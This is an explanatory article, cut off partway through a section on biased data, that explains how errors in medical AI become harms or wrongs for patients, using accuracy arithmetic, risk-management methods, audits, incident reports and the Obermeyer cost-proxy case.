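# How Technical Failures of Medical AI Lead to Ethical Harms for Patients

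## Errors, harms and ethical principles in medical AI

Medical AI is software trained on examples, such as old patient records or labelled scans, to do part of the work of caring for patients. Some of it estimates risks or reads images, and a growing share writes text or acts directly on patient records. All of it makes mistakes. Some mistakes cause moral problems, as when biased data lead to unjust treatment or an invented fact in a note leads to an injury. But many hurt nobody, and a patient can have good reason to complain about a system that made no mistake. Writers on AI ethics tend to trace moral problems in care back to mistakes, but only some of these problems come from them. Working out which ones do takes a few terms from engineering, a few from medical ethics and some simple arithmetic.

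### The systems in use in 2026

Hospitals have used risk scores longer than other kinds of medical AI. A model takes data from the patient's electronic record, such as age, blood results and past admissions, and returns a number, say a 12% chance of readmission within 30 days, or raises an alert when the number passes a threshold. In 2024, 71% of US hospitals in a national survey ran predictive models inside their record systems, up from 66% a year earlier. They most often used them to predict how inpatients would fare. Of the hospitals that belonged to a larger system, 86% had such models, compared with 37% of independent hospitals. A score moves a patient up or down a list, and its effect on care depends on who reads the list and what they do about it.

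AI image readers mark what looks like disease on a scan, slide or photograph. Many count as medical devices, which in the United States need clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, counts about 1,600 cleared or approved AI devices, with more in radiology than in any other field. Most went through the 510(k) pathway, a streamlined process for products that resemble ones already on the market. Resemblance to an older product is weak evidence that a device improves patient outcomes. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of all the AI devices, not only image readers, that the FDA had authorized by early December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and three had studies of outcomes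 such as death, illness or readmission. The search covered one trial registry and one literature database, so it may have missed some studies, though the gap is very wide. The untested devices may work well, but nearly all of them lack published evidence showing whether they help patients.

In clinics, language models turn recorded conversations into visit notes, summarise long charts and draft replies to patients' messages. Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* cites 2024 survey data in which 31.5% of US hospitals had generative AI (AI that produces new text or images) in their record systems and another 24.7% planned to add it within a year. Those figures are already old, and *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) describes a surge in AI use during 2026, including for clinical decisions, among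 doctors who still worry about its accuracy. Patients also use these models on their own. In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults, a quarter said they use chatbots to diagnose symptoms. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) reports that nearly everyone who uses chatbots for health finds the information helpful, but a wrong answer can also seem helpful when it is stated confidently. Regulators have not settled how to handle such tools. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper asking for views on how to assess generative AI devices before sale and monitor them afterwards.

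An agent is a language model that can use other software to look something up, fill in a field or book an appointment. Oracle sells one for nurses that searches the record by voice and does bedside charting (Pennic 2026, *Oracle Health Clinical AI Agent for Nurses Expands Inpatient EHR Automation*). Epic, the largest supplier of hospital record systems in the US, now lets its agents fetch information and perform tasks in other companies' applications (Landi 2026, *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps*). It plans to have agent connections running both ways from 2027 (Deans 2026, *Epic plans incoming and outgoing AI-agent connections for 2027*), which raises the question of who controls access. It is also exploring agents for routine visits (Diaz 2026, *Epic explores AI agents for routine visits*). These sources are trade coverage of launches and plans, so they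 show what vendors offer but provide little evidence of how well the products work. A note-writing model produces a draft for someone to review, but an agent can put an error directly into the record, where it can start to have effects before anyone has looked at it, unless the hospital has set the agent to ask first.

### Errors, hazards, harms and wrongs

*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) proposes a procedure for finding algorithmic errors and planning for their consequences. Its definition of an algorithmic error, which is the usual one, covers inaccurate outputs and correct outputs that the system reached by a clearly flawed route. Suppose a model calls a mole cancerous because a surgeon has drawn on the skin around it. Even if the mole is cancerous and this patient loses nothing, the output counts as an error, because the next patient with ink on the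 skin may have a harmless mole.

A failure mode is a tendency to make the same kind of error whenever certain conditions hold. A model has a failure mode, rather than an isolated error, if it misses fractures whenever the image comes from a particular type of scanner. A hospital that knows about this pattern can plan around it. A model's failure modes may not resemble human ones. Liu and colleagues note that 60–70% of human errors in medical imaging are failures of perception, in which the sign is faint, the reader does not search the whole image, or the reader stops looking after finding one abnormality. Fatigue does not affect a model's search, but the model may miss a fracture that any junior doctor would see. A model and a human reader with the same error rate can therefore make errors on different patients, with different consequences.

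In safety engineering, a hazard is a potential source of harm that can harm people only once they are exposed to it. For example, a dosing model that mishandles kidney failure is a hazard from the day a hospital installs it, but the flaw can't harm anyone until a patient with failing kidneys receives a dose based on the model's advice.

*Detecting Algorithmic Errors and Patient Harms for AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Kale, Hogg and colleagues, 2024) quotes the international standard for risk management of medical devices, which describes harm as "injury or damage to the health of people". Ethicists usually define harm more broadly, as a setback to a person's health or other interests. The broader definition suits medical AI better, since a leaked psychiatric record can lead to someone losing a job without affecting their health. Harm also differs from an adverse event, which in clinical trials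 means any unfavourable outcome during or after an intervention, whether or not the intervention caused it. A count of adverse events in an AI trial therefore does not show how many the AI caused. Kale and colleagues also found in preliminary searches that trial reports on AI devices frequently do not mention adverse events.

A patient is wronged when others fail to do what they owe the patient, such as asking for consent or providing equal treatment, whether or not the patient's health suffers. Ethical risk is the chance that using a system will harm or wrong someone. "Ethical harm", a looser phrase common in writing on AI, can mean either a harm or a wrong.

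An AI model might mark a woman's chest X-ray as normal when it shows a partly collapsed lung. If a radiologist reviews the X-ray twenty minutes later and catches the mistake, the woman gets the same treatment she would have had anyway. The misdiagnosis is an error and the model is a hazard to her, but it does her no harm. Probably no one has wronged her if the hospital had tested the model and assigned a radiologist to catch such misses. The answer is less clear if the hospital had installed the model untested and the radiologist caught the mistake by chance. Some ethicists hold that exposing a person to needless danger wrongs them even if they escape it.

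The second patient is a man with heart failure. When he is admitted, the hospital runs a model that accurately estimates his risk of dying within a year. His doctors use the estimate to decide when to raise palliative care, and his treatment is at least as good as it would have been without it. Nobody tells him that the score exists. The model has made no error and his health has not suffered, but if patients have a claim to know about such scores, the hospital has still wronged him.

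*Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Kikuchi, 2026) reports that 72% of US adults think it extremely or very important that providers tell them about any use of AI in their care. *Most Americans want providers to disclose AI use* (Mukherjee, 2026) reports that nearly half did not know whether their care had already involved AI, and 53% felt they had little or no say in the matter. Patients' wish to be told does not by itself give providers a duty to tell them. Hospitals run many calculations that nobody mentions to patients, and someone who sees no wrong in the heart-failure case will say that the score is another of these. But anyone who does see a wrong there has to accept that some ethical problems with medical AI are not caused by technical failures.

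### Four principles, and sometimes a fifth

Clinicians often use four principles, set out by the philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress in 1979, to decide what they owe a patient. Beneficence is the duty to act for the patient's good. An image-reading model serves this duty when it detects diabetic eye disease early enough for a doctor to save the patient's sight. Non-maleficence is the duty not to inflict harm, and a hospital breaches it by continuing to use a model known to recommend too much insulin. Respect for autonomy means respecting people's capacity to hold their own views and make their own choices. A surgeon respects a patient's autonomy by sharing a model's estimate of her survival, explaining where it came from and letting her weigh it against what she wants from her remaining years. Justice concerns the fair distribution of care and its benefits, so a skin-cancer detector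 that works well only on pale skin is a problem even if its average accuracy is very high.

In *Ethics of AI in healthcare*, Gorelik, Li and colleagues (2025) sorted the patient-related concerns in 227 papers on medical AI under the principles of autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice, and concluded that these four principles cover the field. Privacy, which they placed under non-maleficence, was the most common concern, appearing in 47% of the papers. It was followed by transparency (41%), under autonomy, and bias and discrimination (35%), under justice. The most frequent topic under beneficence, the accuracy and efficiency of care, appeared in 33%. Because the reviewers began with the four principles as their categories, the good fit is slightly weaker evidence for their conclusion. And since 42% of the papers were editorials and only 20% were empirical, the percentages reflect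 what authors worry about rather than how often patients encounter these problems.

AI ethicists often add a fifth principle, explicability, which requires that people can understand how a system arrives at its outputs and that somebody is accountable for them. A doctor can usually give reasons for a decision, and a patient or colleague can challenge them. A deep neural network, the kind of model behind most image readers and language models, produces its outputs through many learned calculations that even its developers cannot readily follow. Supporters of the fifth principle argue that the other four depend on it, because without some account of why a model gave an output, it is hard to check whether the model is helping people, harming them or treating them fairly. Gorelik and colleagues keep to four principles by placing transparency under autonomy and accountability under justice. Whether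 medicine should require explanations at all is contested.

### What the accuracy figures mean

Reports on medical AI describe errors with a few standard measures. Sensitivity is the share of ill patients the model flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients it does not flag. If 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, a model with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% will flag 80 of the ill patients and wrongly flag 90 of the healthy ones.

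| | Ill | Not ill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| No alarm | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

A doctor who sees an alarm wants to know something else: how likely is it that this patient is ill? That is the positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are true. Here it is 80 out of 170, or 47%, so more than half of the alarms are false even though both headline figures look respectable. The healthy outnumber the ill nine to one, and a small error rate among 900 people yields more alarms than a high success rate among 100. In general, where prevalence is the share of patients who have the disease:

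positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

With these numbers, the predictive value is 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.09), or about 47%. If only 20 of the 1,000 had the disease, the same model would produce 16 true alarms and 98 false ones, and the predictive value would drop to 14%.

Overall accuracy, the share of all outputs that are correct, is a poor guide to a model's performance. This model classifies 890 of 1,000 patients correctly, or 89%. A program that never raised an alarm would score 90% but miss every patient it was meant to find. The totals also don't show which patients the errors affect. The table would be the same if all 20 missed patients came from one ethnic group or one clinic.

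Many models give a probability of illness rather than a yes or no. Such a model is well calibrated if, among patients to whom it assigns a 20% risk, about 20 in 100 turn out to be ill. Calibration is separate from the ability to tell ill patients from healthy ones. If 100 of 1,000 patients were ill, a model that gave every patient a 10% risk would be perfectly calibrated for the group but useless for choosing whom to treat. A model can also rank patients correctly and still be poorly calibrated. If it halved everyone's true risk, the order would stay the same, and with its alarm threshold halved as well, it would flag the same people. But a doctor who read "10%" for a patient whose real risk was 20% might send her home.

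The 110 errors in the table do not necessarily result in 110 harms. A nurse may notice some of the 20 missed patients anyway, and for others the best available treatment may make no difference. Most of the 90 false alarms might lead only to a second blood test and an anxious afternoon, while one might lead to a biopsy that goes badly. The man with heart failure would be counted among the correct results. A technical failure must therefore meet some further condition to count as the source of an ethical harm.

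## The steps from a model's error to a patient's injury

A wrong output injures a patient only if other things go wrong after it. Typically, a fault in a model's data or design leads to a wrong output, someone acts on it, and the patient ends up worse off than they would otherwise have been. Engineers have long studied such sequences in other dangerous technologies, including radiotherapy machines, and researchers have applied their methods to medical AI. These methods work well for tracing injuries but less well for wrongs that injure nobody.

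### Where the sequence can break

Suppose a model checks X-rays for broken hips, but its developers trained it on very few patients with deformed bones. A woman with deformed bones falls and breaks her hip. The model marks her X-ray as normal, and a busy emergency doctor accepts the result and sends her home. Within a week, the broken ends slip apart. She now needs a hip replacement, although a few screws would have been enough on the day she fell.

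Somebody could have prevented the injury at almost every step. The developers could have collected more X-rays of deformed bones, or the hospital could have kept such patients away from the model. The doctor could have noticed that the woman couldn't put weight on her leg and ordered a CT scan whatever the model showed. A radiologist reviewing the X-rays the next morning could have called her back. Even if nobody had done any of this, the bone might not have slipped. Better training data would protect every later patient with the same condition, while an alert doctor protects only one but can also catch errors whose causes the developers never thought of.

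*Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper from the surgical society SAGES, traces missed diagnoses and surgical injuries to poor data, people misinterpreting a system's output, and a blurred view during an operation. Retraining the model may not prevent harm from the last two causes.

Many errors do not harm patients. *Evaluating the pathological and clinical implications of errors* examines an AI tool that screens colon biopsies. The tool missed something abnormal in 7.9% of cases, but most of these misses were harmless, often because another biopsy from the same colon showed the disease or because the missed finding was a low-risk polyp that needed no treatment beyond its removal. Judging the tool by its miss rate alone would therefore overestimate its danger. With a faster-moving disease, or only one sample per patient, the same error rate could result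 in far more harm.

### The standard for medical devices

Manufacturers describe these sequences using the terms of ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. In the standard, a sequence of events leads from a hazard to a hazardous situation, in which people are exposed to the hazard. In the hip example, the hazard is the model's tendency to miss fractures in deformed bones. The sequence of events runs from the woman's arrival at the hospital to the doctor's decision. The hazardous situation is that the woman is at home with an untreated fracture, and the harm occurs when the bone slips.

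Risk, in the standard, combines the probability of harm with its severity. Manufacturers often split the probability in two:

probability of harm = probability of the hazardous situation × probability that the situation leads to harm

If one patient in 1,000 goes home with a missed fracture, and the bone slips in a fifth of those patients, the probability of harm is 0.001 × 0.2, or two in 10,000. A better model or a more careful hospital can reduce the number of missed fractures, but the chance that a missed diagnosis causes harm depends mostly on the condition and on how soon somebody notices the mistake.

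ISO 14971 also ranks the ways of reducing risk. Manufacturers should make the design safer if they can, then add protective measures such as alarms, and only then rely on warnings and training. An instruction in the manual for doctors to check every output belongs to the last and weakest group.

The standard covers every kind of medical device. AAMI 34971, a guide from US and British standards bodies, applies it to machine learning. The guide keeps the same process and adds sources of hazards to check: poor data, bias, breaches of privacy and security, users who trust the system too much, and models that continue to change after release. It helps manufacturers find causes they might have overlooked, but they still have to estimate how likely each one is to hurt somebody.

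### Scoring what might go wrong

One common way to find and rank such problems is failure modes and effects analysis. A team lists the steps in a process, works out how each could fail, and scores every failure from 1 to 10 for how often it occurs, how severe its effects are and how hard it is to detect. Multiplying the scores gives a number between 1 and 1,000:

risk priority number = occurrence × severity × lack of detectability

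Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2024), in *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications*, apply a version that medical physicists developed for radiotherapy. Their example is a clinic where AI looks for tumours on a scan and physicians use the result to choose treatment. These are some of their scores:

| Cause of failure | Occurrence | Severity | Lack of detectability | Risk priority number |
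|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model is not robust | 3 | 8 | 10 | 240 |
| A physician misreads the data | 3 | 10 | 4 | 120 |
| Faulty AI output misleads a physician | 6 | 10 | 2 | 120 |
| The input is unsuitable for the model | 2 | 5 | 3 | 30 |
| The network fails | 4 | 4 | 1 | 16 |
| The hardware fails | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |

A model that is not robust can make errors when its input is slightly unusual or faulty. This poses a greater risk to patients than hardware failure or unsuitable input, because a missed tumour can lead to the wrong treatment and the output may look normal. Hardware failure could also delay treatment, but it is rare and obvious. Unsuitable input poses an intermediate risk, since the output will often look odd enough for someone to question it.

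Opacity, the inability of users to see why a model gave an output, matters mainly because it makes errors hard to catch. A doctor who can't tell what the model responded to has less to go on when deciding whether to believe it. Opacity doesn't make the model wrong more often or a missed tumour more dangerous. Mercolli and colleagues chose the worst detectability score, 10, for a model whose robustness and interpretability the clinic knows nothing about. If a useful explanation or an independent second reading lowered that score to 3, the risk priority number would drop from 240 to 72, even though the model would make just as many errors. Mercolli and colleagues, however, expect interpretability to lower the occurrence and severity scores, and rely on checks by physicians to improve detection. They also argue that a clinic can safely use a model it cannot interpret if the rest of the process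 is strong enough.

The arithmetic is less reliable than it looks. An occurrence score of 1 means a failure happens less than 0.01% of the time, and a score of 10 means more than 5%, so a tenfold rise in the score represents at least a 500-fold rise in frequency. A rare catastrophe that staff would usually notice could score 1 × 10 × 3 = 30, the same as unsuitable input. The example's scores are also somewhat inconsistent, because physicians misled by faulty AI output get an occurrence score of 6, although none of the listed causes of faulty output scores above 3. Mercolli and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are subjective and question whether multiplying them is meaningful. Liu and colleagues advise using the result only to decide which problems to examine first, and warn against setting a score below which a risk counts as acceptable.

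### Working backwards with a fault tree

Failure modes and effects analysis works forwards from small failures, while a fault tree works backwards from the bad outcome through everything that could have caused it. The tree's branches meet at an "or" gate if any one of several causes would be enough, and at an "and" gate if all of them have to happen together.

In Mercolli and colleagues' example, the patient gets the wrong treatment if physicians prescribe it or if staff make a mistake in delivering the right one. The AI leads to a wrong prescription only if its output is faulty and the physicians fail to recognise this. The output can be faulty because of a problem with the input or with the model.

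Suppose, for illustration, that the model fails on 4% of scans, the input is bad on 1%, and the two are independent. About 5% of outputs will then be faulty. If physicians miss one faulty output in ten, the "and" gate reduces the figure to 0.5%. But if physicians see the AI's answer before they look at the scan, automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice, may lead them to miss half of the faulty outputs. Then 2.5% of patients are at risk, five times as many. A hospital that based its fault tree on how well its physicians read scans without AI would therefore badly overestimate its protection.

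### Auditing a hip-fracture detector

Liu and colleagues built these methods into their medical algorithmic audit, which developers or hospitals can carry out both before and after a system goes into use. In *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022) applied the audit to a hip-fracture detector trained on 45,786 X-rays taken at the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia.

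The detector was excellent by the usual measures. The researchers tested it and five radiologists on 200 broken hips and 200 unbroken ones. The detector's area under the curve, the chance that it gives a random broken hip a higher score than a random unbroken one, was 0.994, compared with 0.969 for the radiologists. Part of the gap arose because radiologists got credit for a fracture only if they were definite about it. When the researchers also counted less certain answers as positive, the radiologists' figure rose to 0.985.

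The audit begins with scoping, in which the auditors write down what the system is for, what good it should do and which outcomes would be unacceptable. This detector was meant to find fractures in emergency patients so that they would reach a ward and an operating theatre sooner.

Next, in the mapping stage, the auditors trace how data reach the model and what staff do with its output, then score the possible failures. The hip team scored severity and occurrence from 1 to 4. A severity of 4 covered injury, death and extreme loss of trust, and an occurrence of 4 meant several times a day. They left out detectability because staff could not easily have noticed most of the failures in the existing workflow, so nearly every risk would have received the same score. This is worrying because it means the workflow offered little protection.

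The auditors then collect material for testing, including data, earlier results and, if possible, the model itself. Developers may refuse to share its code, but auditors can learn most of what they need by running the model on new cases and recording its outputs.

In testing, the auditors look for patterns in individual errors, compare results across groups of patients, and deliberately change the input to see what makes the model fail. The detector had made ten errors on the 400 X-rays, a rate of 2.5%. A radiologist who reviewed the errors noticed that several were in patients with abnormal bones or joints. The team went back through all 400 images and found six such cases, caused by severe deformities or by Paget's disease, which disrupts the normal renewal of bone. The detector had got three of them wrong. Six cases are too few for a precise estimate, and the result is consistent with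 a true error rate anywhere from about 12% to 88%. But Oakden-Rayner and colleagues were looking for possible dangers to follow up, and three errors were enough for that.

The detector also missed a badly displaced fracture that a human would have spotted easily. Heat maps of the areas that influenced its output suggested that it relied on the inner edge of the bone and often ignored breaks on the outer edge. The displaced pieces may have lined up to look like an intact inner edge, though one case isn't enough to confirm this.

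In a separate test on 81 X-rays from Stanford in California, the detector still ranked broken hips above unbroken ones very well, with an area under the curve of 0.980. But at the alarm threshold chosen in Adelaide, it caught only 75% of the fractures, down from 95.5%. The researchers had to lower the threshold from 0.62 to 0.0001 to get sensitivity back above 95%, which reduced specificity from 100% to 87.8%. They could do this because they already knew which hips were broken. A hospital using the original threshold would have missed one fracture in four and might not have known.

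In the last stage, which Liu and colleagues call reflection, the auditors decide how to respond. Developers can retrain the model or move its threshold. Hospitals can add human checks, restrict the system to certain patients or withdraw it. For the hip detector, the suggested response was to watch for errors in patients with deformed bones and exclude those patients if the problem was confirmed. Liu and colleagues point out that excluding a group can leave its members with worse care than everyone else, which would be unjust.

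### What incident reports show

To study harm that has already happened, rather than the possible harm an audit predicts, researchers have mostly used MAUDE, a public database of reports to the FDA. US manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again.

MAUDE contains at least 266 reports from January 2015 to October 2021 about medical devices that use machine learning. Two thirds described a hazard that had not hurt anyone, 4% described a near miss, and 16% (43 reports) described actual harm. In 23 of those 43, patients received extra X-rays, mostly because a scan had failed. In three, the moving arm of a scanner struck the patient. Only a few resemble the case of the woman with the broken hip, such as one in which a heart monitor's result led its user to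 put off seeking emergency care. Two reports involved deaths. In one, someone had replaced the manufacturer's settings on an ultrasound machine, which then failed to show a leaking heart valve. The other was an anonymous complaint about insulin-dosing software, and the manufacturer could not confirm the complaint.

Only 18 of the 266 reports were about problems with how people used the devices, but 10 of those 18 described harm, compared with 33 of the 248 reports about the devices themselves. Harm was therefore about four times as common in the reports on use. This ratio may overstate the relative danger of misuse, because manufacturers have to report malfunctions that hurt nobody, whereas people may not bother to report misuse unless somebody gets hurt.

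Later counts are larger but not much more informative. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to 823 AI devices. More than 98% of the reports concerned fewer than five devices, and most came from two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a blood-glucose monitor. About 91% described malfunctions. Two were labelled "death", but both reports indicated no link to the device. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counts only 489 adverse events, including 30 injuries and one death, among 691 devices cleared up to July 2023. The two teams probably matched reports to devices differently.

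The reports are too incomplete to show that AI devices rarely hurt anyone. Babic and colleagues found that every report lacked the location of the event, and 73% did not show whether a health professional had filed the report. The form has no suitable category for a model that works badly for one ethnic group or gets worse as its patients change. Nobody knows how often people use each device, so the counts can't give a rate. A company with many reports may also just be more diligent about filing them.

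Indirect harms are also harder to notice. Everyone in the room knows when a scanner arm hits a patient, but a patient whose cancer was missed partly because of a model may find out a year later and never learn that AI was involved. In their plan for a review of regulators' databases, Kale et al. (2024) expected reports of such indirect harms to be especially scarce. The counts also stop in 2023, before hospitals had much experience with language models. Software that only drafts notes generally doesn't count as a medical device in the US, so its makers have no duty to report its mistakes to MAUDE.

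### What trials record

Randomised trials should do better, because they compare similar patients treated with and without AI. Under CONSORT-AI, the reporting guideline for such trials, researchers should describe how they identified the AI's errors and what they found, or explain why they didn't look. Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, checked 74 reports from 73 trials. Only 27 reports fully met this requirement, and none fully described what happened when the input was poor or missing.

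Trials in primary care have similar gaps. *Reporting Quality of AI Intervention in Randomized Controlled Trials in Primary Care* found that information about errors was consistently lacking across 35 trials. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* reviewed 11 studies, two of which had planned to monitor adverse events. A third reported harms afterwards, and none of the three found a severe event caused by the AI. None of the 11 recorded how often clinicians followed or overrode the AI's advice, so even if a study had found an injury, it would have been hard to show how the AI had led to it.

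Poor reporting of harm is not limited to AI trials. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* cites a review of 133 trial reports in leading medical journals, which found that 27% of the reports gave no information on severe adverse events. It also notes that trials cannot detect differences in rare harms. The median trial in Ko and colleagues' review had 100 participants. If 50 of them used the AI and none were harmed, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 6%.

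Kale and colleagues set out to measure how often AI errors and injuries occur in randomised trials of AI devices. They screened 11,913 papers, kept 423 for a closer look and planned to finish their analysis in July 2024. The results do not appear to have been published, so there is no overall estimate of how many errors in trials lead to injury.

Some newer studies are designed to trace errors to their consequences. *Systematic assessment of the medical utility of radiology and diagnostic Artificial Intelligence* is the protocol for a British trial of fracture detection. The trial's main outcome is the proportion of patients who have unnecessary contact with the health service, such as a return to the emergency department after a missed fracture or a trip to the fracture clinic for a bone that was never broken. *A protocol for retrospective evaluation of potential patient-level harms* describes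 how a Dutch team will use past records to estimate the harm that a blood-culture algorithm could have done, and then decide whether to introduce it. Hospitals could sensibly follow the same order for many other tools.

### Wrongs that injure nobody

All these methods depend on somebody deciding what counts as a bad outcome. ISO 14971 defines harm as injury to people's health or damage to property or the environment. This definition covers a broken scanner but not doctors using AI without telling the patient.

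A team looking for technical failures would not list the case of the man with heart failure whose doctors never mentioned his risk score, because the model was accurate. If the team did list the failure to tell patients, it might give it an occurrence of 10, because it happens to everyone, and a lack of detectability of 10, because he has no way of finding out. Severity would be 1, which means "no effect". The product is 100, more than three times the score for unsuitable input in the imaging example, but it is high only because the practice is common and well hidden, and the team has still rated the practice as having no effect.

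A team could raise the severity score, but it would then have to decide how many undisclosed scores are as bad as one broken hip, and no scale gives that number. The hip audit went a small way in this direction by placing extreme loss of trust alongside injury and death. Loss of trust is a poor measure, though, because patients lose trust only when they discover what happened, so a hospital that hid it from them would score better than one that told them.

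Overall scores can also hide unequal treatment. The detector's three errors on abnormal bones were only 0.75% of the 400 X-rays, but they affected half the patients with abnormal bones. Comparing results between groups can reveal this, but only if the hospital has the data. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had no information on race or ethnicity, so they could not check whether the detector worked equally well across racial and ethnic groups.

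A defender of these methods could reply that engineers designed them to prevent injuries, and that consent and fairness are matters for ethics committees and the law. That is reasonable as long as nobody treats a low risk score as ethical approval. Parts of the methods can also help identify ethical wrongs. A fault tree needs no severity score, so a hospital could put "patient not told about the AI" at the top and work backwards to find the causes. In Liu and colleagues' scoping stage, auditors already name outcomes that they will not accept. If a hospital added certain wrongs to that list, it would have to stop or change any system that caused them, however few people the system injured.

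## Biased data and unequal care

The hip-fracture detector did much worse on patients with abnormal bones than on other patients. A common cause of such uneven performance is data bias, a systematic gap between the data a model learned from and the patients or condition that data should describe. When a model performs poorly for patients of a particular sex or race, or for patients with low incomes, its errors raise a question of justice as well as safety. But differences in errors between groups are not always unjust, and some ways of removing them do more harm than good.

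### How data come to favour some patients

*Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* (Drukker, Chen and colleagues, 2023) lists 29 sources of bias in medical imaging alone. Three problems account for much of the unequal care: groups missing from the data, measurements that mean different things for different groups, and accurate records of care that was already unequal.

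*Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (Chen, Pierson and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. Its developers had records of 703,782 adults, but women made up only 6.38% of the patients in the training data, and the model performed worse for them. Although that share amounts to tens of thousands of women, developers usually train a model to minimize its total error, and when 94% of patients are men, more accurate predictions for women do little to reduce the total. A woman in hospital with an infection might be taking an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys. If the model misses early signs that would have set off an alert for a man with similar results, her doctors may continue the drug for two more days.

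People are missing from medical data for many reasons. Undocumented migrants may avoid hospitals because they fear deportation, and researchers often exclude people with complicated illnesses from trials. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that 94% of adults with asthma would have been ineligible for the trials used to define asthma treatment. In France and Canada, the national health databases don't record race or ethnicity, so nobody can use them to check whether a model works equally well for different ethnic groups.

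Measurements can mislead even when every group is well represented. For years, laboratories multiplied the estimated kidney function of Black patients by a fixed number, on the theory that they had more muscle. SmarterArticles' *Medical AI Passed the Audit* (2026) gives the number as 1.212 in one of the standard equations, which would raise a Black man's result from 17 to 20.6. US patients can generally start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant once the figure falls to 20, so he would have had to get sicker first. Experts recommended dropping the adjustment in 2021, but a model trained on older records will treat his 20.6 and another patient's unadjusted 20.6 as the same degree of illness. Lung tests had a similar problem, with doctors missing lung disease in Black patients. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* reports that an American Thoracic Society panel decided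 in 2023 that race should no longer affect how doctors interpret the tests.

Ordinary entries in a patient's record can also reflect how often the patient sees a doctor. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* cites a stroke model whose predictors included colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury. People who see doctors often are more likely to have these entries, which have little to do with strokes. A man who can't afford to see a doctor has few of them, and the model may predict that he is healthy because they are missing.

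Records of unequal care may contain no errors. Drukker and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts whether a patient will go to intensive care. If doctors at a hospital have been slower to admit people from a poor neighbourhood, the records will correctly show that they were not admitted, and the model will learn to predict the same for future patients. When a woman from that neighbourhood arrives with severe pneumonia, she gets a low score, and the last bed may go to someone less ill.

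The two models also need different remedies. Collecting more records of women would probably improve the kidney model, but more records from the hospital with unequal admissions would only make the intensive-care model copy the hospital's habits more exactly. That model's developers would have to train it to predict something else, such as which patients would die or deteriorate without intensive care, and that information is much harder to find in a database.

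### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

The best-known case of racial bias in medical AI involved a poor choice of what to predict. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that US health systems and insurers used to select patients for "high-risk care management" programmes. The programmes provide help from dedicated nurses and extra appointments. They are expensive, so health systems try to reserve them for the people who need them most. By industry estimates, tools of this kind scored about 200 million people in the US each year.

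The researchers examined the scores and health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm used a year of each patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, drugs and costs, to predict how much the patient's care would cost the following year. It did not use race. The hospital automatically put patients above the 97th percentile of scores forward for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

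The algorithm used cost as a proxy label, a recorded quantity that stands in for the one that matters, in this case need. The score predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. Anyone who checked the algorithm only against cost would have found little sign of racial bias.

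But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. They also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse anaemia. The scores did not reflect this difference because less money was spent on Black patients' care, on average $1,801 a year less than for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower spending, including difficulty getting to appointments, discrimination by doctors and patients' distrust of the health system.

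A simple example shows how a perfect prediction of cost can understate need. Two women have equally severe diabetes and heart disease, and proper treatment for either would cost $10,000 a year. One lives near a clinic and gets 90% of the care she needs. The other can't easily take time off work and gets 60%. If

cost = need × share of needed care received

then the first woman's care costs $9,000 and the second woman's costs $6,000. With a cut-off of $8,000, only the first gets extra help. To reach the cut-off, someone with the second woman's access to care would have to be ill enough to need $13,333 of treatment, compared with $8,889 for someone with the first woman's access. More data would not help, because the algorithm already predicts both costs perfectly.

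To estimate the effect on selection, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No real algorithm could match this, since the simulation used patients' actual health rather than a prediction of it. The researchers therefore also trained new models on the hospital's data. When they used total cost as the label, 14.1% of the highest-risk group were Black. When they used the number of active chronic conditions, the figure was 26.7%. The highest-risk group under this second label accounted for a smaller share of all costs (12.1% instead of 16.5%) but a larger share of all active chronic conditions (14.8% instead of 10.5%), which better suits a programme for the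 sickest patients.

Doctors made the final decision about who joined the programme, but they corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. If the hospital had picked patients at random from those with the same scores, the share would have been 18.3%.

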